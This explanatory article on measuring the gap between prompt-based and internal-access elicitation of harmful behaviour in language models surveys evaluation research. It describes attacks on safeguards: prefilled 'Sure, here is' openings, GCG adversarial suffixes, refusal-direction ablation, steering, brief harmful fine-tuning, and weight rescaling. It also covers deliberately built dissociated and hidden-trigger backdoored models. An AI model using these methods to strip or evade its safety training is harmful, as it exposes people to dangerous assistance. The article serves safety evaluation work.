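# The gap between black-box and white-box elicitation as a measure of how deep safety training goes

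## Safety training, elicitation and levels of access

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators check the result by elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show the most it can do or the worst it will do. In black-box elicitation they write prompts and read the answers, while in white-box elicitation they change the model's internals, such as its weights or activations. The gap between the two is the difference between what the best prompting and the best internal intervention draw from the same model. When the gap is wide, the model behaves well when prompted but badly once someone alters its internals.

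The gap between black-box and white-box elicitation can be wide. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose weights Google has published. Neither version gave a harmful answer to harmful requests. The researchers then added a fixed signal to each model's internal state at one middle layer, about 6% as strong as the normal activity there. The first version kept refusing, but the second complied with 96% of harmful requests. A random signal of the same strength had no effect on the second version. Someone testing the two with plain requests through a chat window would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. The researchers had trained the second version, which they call "dissociated", to fail in this way, so the result shows that such a model can exist but not how often ordinary training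 produces one.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units that take in numbers and pass numbers on. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists and passes them to the next, and the last layer produces a score for each possible next token. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they stay the same across prompts. The activations are the numbers passing through the layers as the model processes a particular text, so they change with every prompt.

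To train a model, the developer measures how far its output is from the desired one and computes how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. These values together are called the gradient. The developer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process. An auditor can run the same computation with the weights fixed to learn how changing an activation or the prompt would alter the output.

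The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, which runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns to represent patterns in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, so the model can pick up harmful knowledge. Post-training then refines the model with far less computing power. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as ideal answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind that people prefer.

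Most safety training happens during post-training, so a model usually learns to refuse after it has acquired the knowledge it is supposed to withhold. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can target these late training steps to recover the underlying harmful capabilities.

Experiments on ordinary models support the warning. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports tests of the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations whose removal makes the model stop refusing. A direction is a pattern across the activations in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportion. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, refused 71.3% of harmful requests. With one direction removed, it failed to refuse 99.8% of them. Adding such a direction raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.8% to 99.8%.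 IBM's Granite 3.1 2B showed similar results. These figures count refusals, and a model that fails to refuse may not have given a usable harmful answer.

### What each level of access allows

An evaluator needs access to a model's activations to remove a direction from them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the usual names for levels of access from software testing and adds two of its own. Outside-the-box access covers information about how a developer built and deployed a system. "De facto" white-box access lets auditors work on a model's internals but not copy its weights.

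| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, and nothing more | Test questions, handwritten jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals), prefilling where the interface allows it |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some further signals, such as token probabilities, raw reasoning text or a fine-tuning service | Measuring how likely an unseen answer is, retraining on chosen examples |
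| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, both to read and to change | Probes, steering, gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | Choosing what to test, tracing a fault to its source |

Papers draw the boundaries between black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues put all fine-tuning under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call fine-tuning grey-box when the evaluator supplies only the data, and white-box when the evaluator can also redefine the error that training reduces. They count access to raw reasoning text as black-box, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-,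 Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses grey-box to mean having server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no view of the model's internals. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little without also listing what was provided.

Auditors can also do white-box work without receiving a copy of the model. With the "de facto" access that Casper and colleagues describe, they run whatever procedures they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

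Prefilling is the simplest technique after prompting. The evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. Because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, an answer that opens with agreement is less likely to turn into a refusal. NIST lists a weaker related technique, prefix injection, in which the evaluator only asks the model, in the prompt, to begin that way.

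Token probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who samples a hundred answers has about a nine in ten chance of never seeing it. With access to token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely a given harmful answer is without having to sample it.

In a fine-tuning test, the evaluator trains the model further on examples they choose. Jiang and colleagues used harmful requests paired with compliant answers, with four pairs in each training step. They assumed that enough of this training would make any small open model comply, so they measured how quickly it happened. The ordinary Gemma, which had withstood the 6% push, complied with at least 80% of harmful requests after an average of ten steps, or forty examples.

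A linear probe is a simple classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's activations to detect some property of what the model is doing. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. To find their vector, Jiang and colleagues ran the ordinary Gemma and a deliberately harmful version on the same requests, averaged each model's activations, and took the difference between the two averages.

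Both techniques need white-box access, but a probe is a static test, which observes outputs or activations without changing the model, while steering and fine-tuning are interventions. In the Gemma case, this distinction mattered more than the level of access. A probe trained on the ordinary model distinguished refusals from compliant answers almost perfectly in both the ordinary and the dissociated versions, so it revealed no difference between them. The difference appeared only when the researchers intervened.

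### Finding an attack and delivering it

"White-box attack" can mean that finding the attack required access to the model's internals, or that carrying it out does. NIST distinguishes these by classifying attackers both by what they know about a system and by what they can control in it.

The standard example is a search method called GCG. It adds a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request, uses gradients to estimate which substitutions would make the model more likely to agree, tries the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The search needs white-box access, but anyone can paste the resulting string into an ordinary chat window. Jiang and colleagues ran GCG on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, again one ordinary and one dissociated, with 25 harmful requests for each. The strings got the dissociated model to give harmful answers to 52% of the requests, compared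 with 16% for the ordinary one.

An attacker does not always need access to the target model's internals. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, closed models released in 2023, were found by gradient search on an open model and also worked on the closed ones. A customer of a public fine-tuning service can also change a model's weights without seeing them, which NIST counts as control over the model.

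The access used to search for attacks matters mostly to the auditor, because it determines which attacks an audit can find. The threat depends on how an attack is delivered. Customers of a closed model can enter a string of odd tokens, but they cannot add a vector to the model's activations, so a successful steering test does not show anything they could do. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can do both.

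Treating plain requests and searched strings as the same kind of prompting also distorts the gap. The dissociated Llama gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests, 52% of requests with the searched strings, and 83% under steering. The samples were small and not identical, so the comparison is rough. An evaluator who compared only plain requests with steering would attribute the whole difference to internal changes, even though anyone who knew the strings could produce much of it through ordinary input. The measured gap therefore depends a good deal on how researchers define "the best prompting".

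### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A refusal is evidence about what a model tends to do, and it leaves open what the model can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. A capability is a property of which more is never worse. If $\theta$ is a model's level of capability and $b$ the difficulty of a task, the standard formula for the chance of success is

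$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steeply it rises. A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, and a model can have too much of it as well as too little. Each task then has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the formula becomes a product of two curves,

$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

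which has the shape of a hill. One of their examples is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth most on average. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one the third, though either may be perfectly able to do the sum.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted task success across six model families better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They measured mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the general distinction between capabilities and propensities more than any particular claim about dangerous behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method to further traits, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI also suggests considering propensities.

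A safety test needs to measure both a model's capabilities and its propensities, because each can hide the other. When a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could. Brundage and colleagues therefore list versions of a model with minimal safeguards among the things auditors might receive, so that refusals do not distort capability tests. Capability alone is also a poor guide to risk, since two models equally capable in chemistry may differ entirely in whom they will help. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, uses "elicitation" for both capabilities and propensities and classes it as a black-box technique. Fine-tuning and steering can elicit both by acting on the model's internals, but the evidence is harder to interpret for propensities. Knowledge that appears after training on forty examples was very probably in the weights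 already, whereas a willingness to cause harm that appears after the same training may have come from the examples.

### Two questions about the gap

The size of the gap may not measure how deep safety training goes, because different interventions can give conflicting results. A refusal that a 6% push can overturn does not look deep. But the ordinary Gemma resisted that push completely and then lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on forty examples, so its training looks deep when tested by the push and shallow when tested by fine-tuning. "Deep" also has several meanings, and a large enough change can make any network produce almost anything.

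The other question is whether auditors of capability and safety should be required to have white-box access. This is fairly easy to justify for models with published weights, because attackers already have that access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of such models has to include malicious fine-tuning. The dispute is over closed models. Their users control only the input, and giving outsiders deeper access raises the risk that weights or trade secrets leak. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that its developer will deploy only as a black box. That argument can hold whatever the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation measures, because an auditor can use gradients to find harmful prompts they would otherwise miss.

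## How the gap is measured

An auditor observes only the worst behavior that a search has found, not the worst the model would do. Behavior can be scored from 0 to 1, for example by the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. $B$ is the highest score that any prompting method would draw from the model, and $W$ is the highest that any intervention would. $b$ and $w$ are the highest scores that the evaluators reached by each route. The gap of interest is $W - B$, but evaluators can only measure $w - b$.

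### Bounds on the true gap

$B$ is the maximum score over a set of prompting methods that includes the one that produced $b$, so $b$ cannot exceed $B$. Likewise, $w$ cannot exceed $W$. Both limits apply to exact scores. A measured score can exceed the true score by luck if an evaluator tries forty methods on a few questions and keeps the best result, and an automatic grader can err in either direction.

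$W$ is also at least as large as $B$, provided that the permitted interventions include changing nothing and choosing any prompt. Anyone who holds the weights can do both, so the true gap is never negative. Researchers who attack classifiers have used this as a check for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists black-box attacks beating white-box ones as one sign that a defence has only spoiled the gradients that the white-box attack relies on.

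The measured gap has no such fixed relation to the true one. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(w - b) - (W - B) = (B - b) - (W - w).$$

The error in the measured gap is what the prompting search missed minus what the intervention search missed. Suppose $B$ is 0.60 and $W$ is 0.90, so the true gap is 0.30. A team that tries a few plain requests and then fine-tunes carefully might find $b = 0.10$ and $w = 0.85$, and report a gap of 0.75. Skilled jailbreakers with one clumsy steering vector might find $b = 0.55$ and $w = 0.65$, and report a gap of 0.10. Both results are consistent with the bounds. Even a very large measured gap does not prove that the true gap is above zero, because $B$ could lie anywhere between $b$ and $W$.

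Weak prompting would inflate the gap for the dissociated Llama that Jiang and colleagues built, and it is an easy mistake because plain requests take almost no effort. Attack prompts are not always stronger, though. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the ordinary ones. An evaluator should therefore take $b$ from whichever kind of prompt worked better.

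There may also be no practical way to bring $b$ close to $B$. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) concludes that black-box testing alone cannot guarantee the worst-case behavior of models that misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger. In its construction, a cryptographic function determines which inputs are triggers, so they share no pattern that a tester could look for. The construction also leaves no recognizable structure in the weights, so some white-box searches would miss it too. These results apply to models built to be as hard to test as possible, and they give no reason to think that ordinary training produces such triggers.

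White-box searches fall short as well. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B after training them to forget hazardous biology. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the models, and a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. On the remaining models the measured $w$ fell below $b$, which is impossible for the true values. The sensible correction is to report the larger of the two as $w$. Although $w$ is not guaranteed to exceed $B$, in this experiment it was usually a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts could achieve.

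### What a gap near zero means

The gap can be close to zero for two very different models: one in which nothing was suppressed, so prompts already elicit everything the model can do, and one that has nothing for a white-box intervention to recover.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of the first kind, Qwen2.5 1.5B. It complied with 75% of dangerous biology requests as released and 79% after fine-tuning to stop it refusing. The difference is small because the released model rarely refused. The usual candidates for the second kind are models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such models seemed to resist more fine-tuning than any related work had tried. If that holds, both $b$ and $w$ are low.

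A failed search also produces a small gap. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the even smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B on harmful examples, its compliance fell from 74% to 51%, and its accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 51% to 45%. Their other removal method found no usable refusal direction in that model. Taken literally, the gap is negative, but this shows only that the fine-tuning damaged the model.

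A small difference between $w$ and $b$ can have several causes, which the two scores help to narrow down. If both are high, such as 0.75 and 0.79, the model hardly refuses, while scores such as 0.03 and 0.05 mean that it either lacks the ability or has so far withstood the search.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the most direct attempt to put a number on the gap. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally they would put realistic requests for dangerous help to both versions and have experts check the answers. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one would itself be a security risk, so they estimate the quantity as a product:

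$$E = A \times C,$$

where $A$ is accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects and $C$ is the compliance rate.

The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. As a precaution against refusals, the toolkit ignores the written answer and records whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability as its first token. This gives an answer even when the model would have refused. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write open-ended dangerous questions and kept those that a safety classifier did not mark as safe: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, then judged whether each answer complied.

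Dombrowski and colleagues used two methods to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 72B. The first was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The second was refusal ablation, which requires no training and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use its refusal direction. They also fine-tuned on harmless data to see what a well-meaning developer might do by accident. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 safe examples, many of them explicit refusals, raised its compliance with biology requests from about zero to 86%, compared with 73% for the 51 harmful examples.

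Both methods left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged in all but the smallest models, so the original safeguards had suppressed compliance without removing the knowledge. The researchers also measured answer quality by asking each model 100 trivia questions and having Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the replies. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.93 to 0.70, although its WMDP biology accuracy stayed at 73%. Refusal ablation lowered the 8B model's score by only 0.01, and fine-tuning lowered the 405B model's by only 0.05. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss substantial damage, and the product $E$ probably exaggerates how much help a badly fine-tuned small model could give.

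The product also assumes that a model which answers harmless questions about toxins well will answer dangerous ones equally well, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that it overstates the danger if that is false. A model that knows nothing and refuses nothing would still get an $E$ of about 0.25 by guessing among four letters. The "before" score comes from plain questions with no jailbreaks, so $b$ is low and the gap is larger than one measured against the best prompting. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the group's own summary of the work, warns that the small training sets may not bring out everything a model can do, which would make the measured gap too small.

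### Separating capability from suppression

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens as models grow, but this does not imply that safety training is shallower in larger models.

Their rounded figures make a convenient illustration. Accuracy on biology is about 55% at 1B and 85% at 405B. Let compliance be 5% before removal and 95% after it at both sizes. Then the gaps are

$$0.55 \times (0.95 - 0.05) \approx 0.50 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.85 \times (0.95 - 0.05) \approx 0.77.$$

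Compliance has changed by the same amount in both models. The gap is half as large again at 405B only because the bigger model knows more. Dividing by the score after removal takes the knowledge out. If accuracy stays the same before and after, it cancels, and what remains is

$$\frac{w - b}{w} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{after}}},$$

which is about 0.95 for both models. This is the share of the recoverable capability that the safeguards were hiding.

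The 95% in the example is close to the top of the range in the data, and many models fell short of it. The table gives the biology results that Dombrowski and colleagues measured for fine-tuning on the 51 harmful requests. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Raw gap | Gap divided by score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
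| 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The raw gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the divided figure shows no trend with size. Rising accuracy accounts for somewhat more than half of the doubling, and higher compliance after fine-tuning accounts for the rest. The 70B model stands out because, as released, it already complied with 18% of the requests. The 405B figure is probably too low. At every smaller size, ablating refusal led to higher compliance than fine-tuning on these 51 examples, but the researchers could not produce a good ablated version of the 405B model.

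The raw gap is still useful to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because a more knowledgeable model can do more harm once its refusals are gone. The divided figure comes closer to describing the safety training, but any model that refuses nearly everything when asked plainly will score close to 1 once some intervention works, whether that took ten training steps or ten thousand. The figure is also unreliable when $w$ is tiny, since a change from 0.01 to 0.02 gives 0.5.

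### Fixed effort and effort to failure

With no limit on effort, $W$ is uninformative, because enough fine-tuning makes almost any network comply. Let $h(e)$ be a model's harmfulness after effort $e$. An evaluator can fix an effort $e^*$ and record $h(e^*)$, or fix a level of harm $h^*$ and record the smallest $e$ for which $h(e)$ reaches it. Effort might mean training steps, examples, tokens, or the size of a change to the activations.

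*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) held effort fixed by trying 40 settings for each of nine kinds of attack on each of 21 open models. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Without the limit on lost usefulness, the search drove Qwen3 8B to a high harmfulness score while its general accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state is unlikely to be much help to anyone planning an attack.

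The worst-case scores of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences all lay between 0.86 and 0.90, so the test hardly distinguishes these models. Fixed-effort results depend heavily on the effort chosen. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of an attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in that comparison scored at least 0.82.

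*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) plots harmfulness throughout fine-tuning rather than at a single stopping point. The researchers applied six defences to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, measuring harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it began. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 for the undefended version. The defence that held up most clearly was VAA on Zephyr 7B, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. However, that model started with much lower general ability than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 against 0.664), which may explain some of its low harmfulness. Zloczower and colleagues do not claim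 that VAA would withstand a longer attack.

Measuring how much effort it takes to break a model preserves differences that scores at a fixed effort lose. Jiang and colleagues did this when they counted the fine-tuning steps needed to break the ordinary Gemma. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use a more developed measure for knowledge in *DETER*. They trained small models on text with most medical content filtered out, and at regular intervals added an update that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Then they counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one, using whichever learning rate worked fastest. At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million against their method, roughly 20 times as many. A standard unlearning method applied after training raised the number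 to only 1.5 times that for filtering alone.

Dividing by a baseline makes results comparable across model sizes, but it can also make them look more impressive than they are. At about 20 pre-training tokens per parameter, 2.09 million tokens is around 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. So although the suppression is far more durable than that of competing methods, it still takes little training to undo.

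Effort to failure is more directly related to depth. Two models might both reach a harmfulness of 0.85 within the allowed effort, one after ten steps and the other after ten thousand, and only effort to failure would show the difference. Fixed effort is the better guide to risk, because it estimates what an attacker with a given budget would get.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows, however, that counting steps has a serious flaw. A model's weights can be rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before but learns faster or slower. A toy model whose output is the product of two weights, $q$ and $k$, shows why. One small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to $q^2 + k^2$. With $q = k = 1$, that factor is 2. With $q = 8$ and $k = 1/8$, the product is still 1, but the factor is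 about 64, so the first step moves the output about 32 times as far. The attention layers of a language model contain products of this kind, and rescaling the weights in them takes a single pass and no training.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology questions, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the training questions, the filtered model 58.5%, and the rescaled filtered model 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction increased the steps it needed to pass 60% from 125 to 225, more than the 150 needed by the filtered model without rescaling. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so filtering may have had some effect that rescaling did not remove. The experiment used only plain gradient descent and three runs per setting,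 but it shows that the number of steps partly depends on the arbitrary scaling of the weights.

To fix this, they define recovery time as the shortest over a family of attacks, including any that rescale the weights first. The earlier argument about bounds then applies in reverse, because measured effort can only overstate the true minimum. An evaluator who breaks a model in 500 steps has shown that 500 are enough, but a better attack might need only 50. A poor attacker therefore makes safety training look deeper than it is. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that suggests how large the error can be. According to the review, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside teams that attacked such defences estimated that the best ones withstand several hundred.

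### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results for a model both with and without its safeguards. Their "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have to create this version by removing the refusals from a trained model.

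The score without safeguards estimates the harm possible if someone stole the weights or stripped out the refusals, and the score with them estimates what a customer could get through an ordinary interface. Bowen and colleagues set out four combinations of capability and refusal. A model with no dangerous capabilities that refuses reliably is probably safe to release in any form. One that lacks them but refuses poorly may be safe for now, though its developer will need better safeguards for the next model. For a capable model that refuses reliably, a restricted interface may be acceptable, but publishing the weights is not. A capable model that refuses poorly needs stronger safeguards before any deployment. Only the capable model that refuses reliably has a large gap. The safest and most dangerous combinations both have small gaps, so readers could not tell them apart if a developer published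 only the difference between the scores.

To show how this would work, they tested four models from 2024, using multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate capability and 39 dangerous open-ended questions to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on capability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%. If models that score above 60% on capability should not be released without safeguards, o1 could be released through a restricted interface, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards first. The figures illustrate the method, but with so few questions they are weak evidence about the models themselves.

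One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so if a model cannot do anything dangerous, its refusals don't matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that a developer can still use refusal rates to tell whether its safeguards will be good enough for a later, more capable model. Another objection is that a version of the model that refuses nothing is dangerous to create and store. They answer that developers can restrict access to it and guard it closely. They also concede that their proposal is aimed at misuse by people. If a model is itself deceptive, capability scores may be a poor measure of the danger, with or without the safeguards.

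## What makes safety training shallow or deep

Researchers use "depth" for at least four properties of safety training, which is one reason different attacks rank the same models differently. Token depth is how far into a reply the training changes what a model writes. Spread is how much of the model's internal representation is involved in refusal, from a single direction to many overlapping mechanisms. Durability is how much retraining it takes to undo the safety training. Removal is whether the training erases dangerous information from the weights or only stops the model from using it.

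A model can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of such an answer, the retrained model replied harmfully to 4.5% of requests, compared with 57.0% for the original. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it replied harmfully to 55.2%. Its refusals reached far into a reply but were not very durable. The retraining presumably left the model's knowledge unchanged, since it was not meant to remove any.

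### Training that stops at the first few tokens

The same paper introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues suspected that the training had taught the model little beyond these openings.

To check, they compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which have been through pre-training only. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At each position in an answer, they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token:

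$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and $\pi$ gives a model's next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the chat and base models' probabilities match and grows as they differ. In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than deep into the harmful answer, where the chat model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

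Changing the opening is enough to pass an ordinary test. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can push the product to almost zero by lowering the first factor alone. If an attacker then supplies $h_1$, only the second factor matters, and the training may never have touched it.

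This shortcut, learning only to open with a refusal, is easy even for a base model. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply was started with "I apologize, but I cannot", because pre-training had already taught it how such sentences usually continue. Standard safety training does little to discourage the shortcut. People who write example answers rarely begin explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

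Qi and colleagues argue that several attacks exploit the same weakness. GCG usually searches for strings of odd tokens that make an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. Sampling many replies at different randomness settings sometimes produces one that skips the refusal by chance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's predictions most for the first tokens, and six training steps raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

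To fix this, they trained the model on 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's own answers. After this training, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

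| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Original | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG strings | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The retrained model is safer in every row, yet the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation is wider. If $b$ comes from the best attack that leaves the weights alone and $w$ from fine-tuning, the gap is $88.9 - 57.0 = 31.9$ points for the original model and $55.2 - 18.4 = 36.8$ points for the retrained one. Divided by $w$, it rises from 0.36 to 0.67. Retraining helped more against prompts than against fine-tuning, so an evaluator who treated the gap as a measure of shallowness would conclude that retraining had made the safety training shallower.

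A second experiment suggests that the opening tokens also matter for durability. Qi and colleagues penalised fine-tuning for moving the model's probabilities away from their original values, with a much stronger penalty on the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 86.2% when the penalty was weak on every token. A strong penalty on every token lowered the rate to 0.5%, but it stopped the model from learning harmless tasks such as school mathematics. The penalty protects a fine-tuning service, where the developer runs the training, but someone who holds the weights can leave it out.

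### Refusing later in a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would still refuse when their response already began with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. On one benchmark, an opening of 25 tokens cut the refusal rates of ordinary models from about 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer openings, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Models trained on recovery examples, in which a response starts harmfully and then turns to a refusal, refused only about 40% of the time at 500 tokens. This suggests that they had learned to refuse only within roughly the range they had practised. Further fine-tuning also weakened this training: with a 100-token opening, fifty steps on harmless instructions cut one such model's refusal rate from 90% to 10%.

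The models' activations still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues took the special tokens that chat models use to mark the start of the assistant's turn, inserted them into the middle of a reply, and trained a linear probe on the activations there. The probe separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, and clearly outperformed probes on the last token of the reply. On Gemma 2 9B, it still caught more than 99% of replies with 100-token openings after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% after harmful fine-tuning.

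A probe can succeed on information the model never uses, and harm is easy to detect when hundreds of tokens of plainly harmful text come before the marker. Inserting the marker and letting the model continue is a simpler test that gives better evidence. When the researchers did this, refusals often came back. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. It rarely refused without the marker, but its ability to refuse had survived the long opening.

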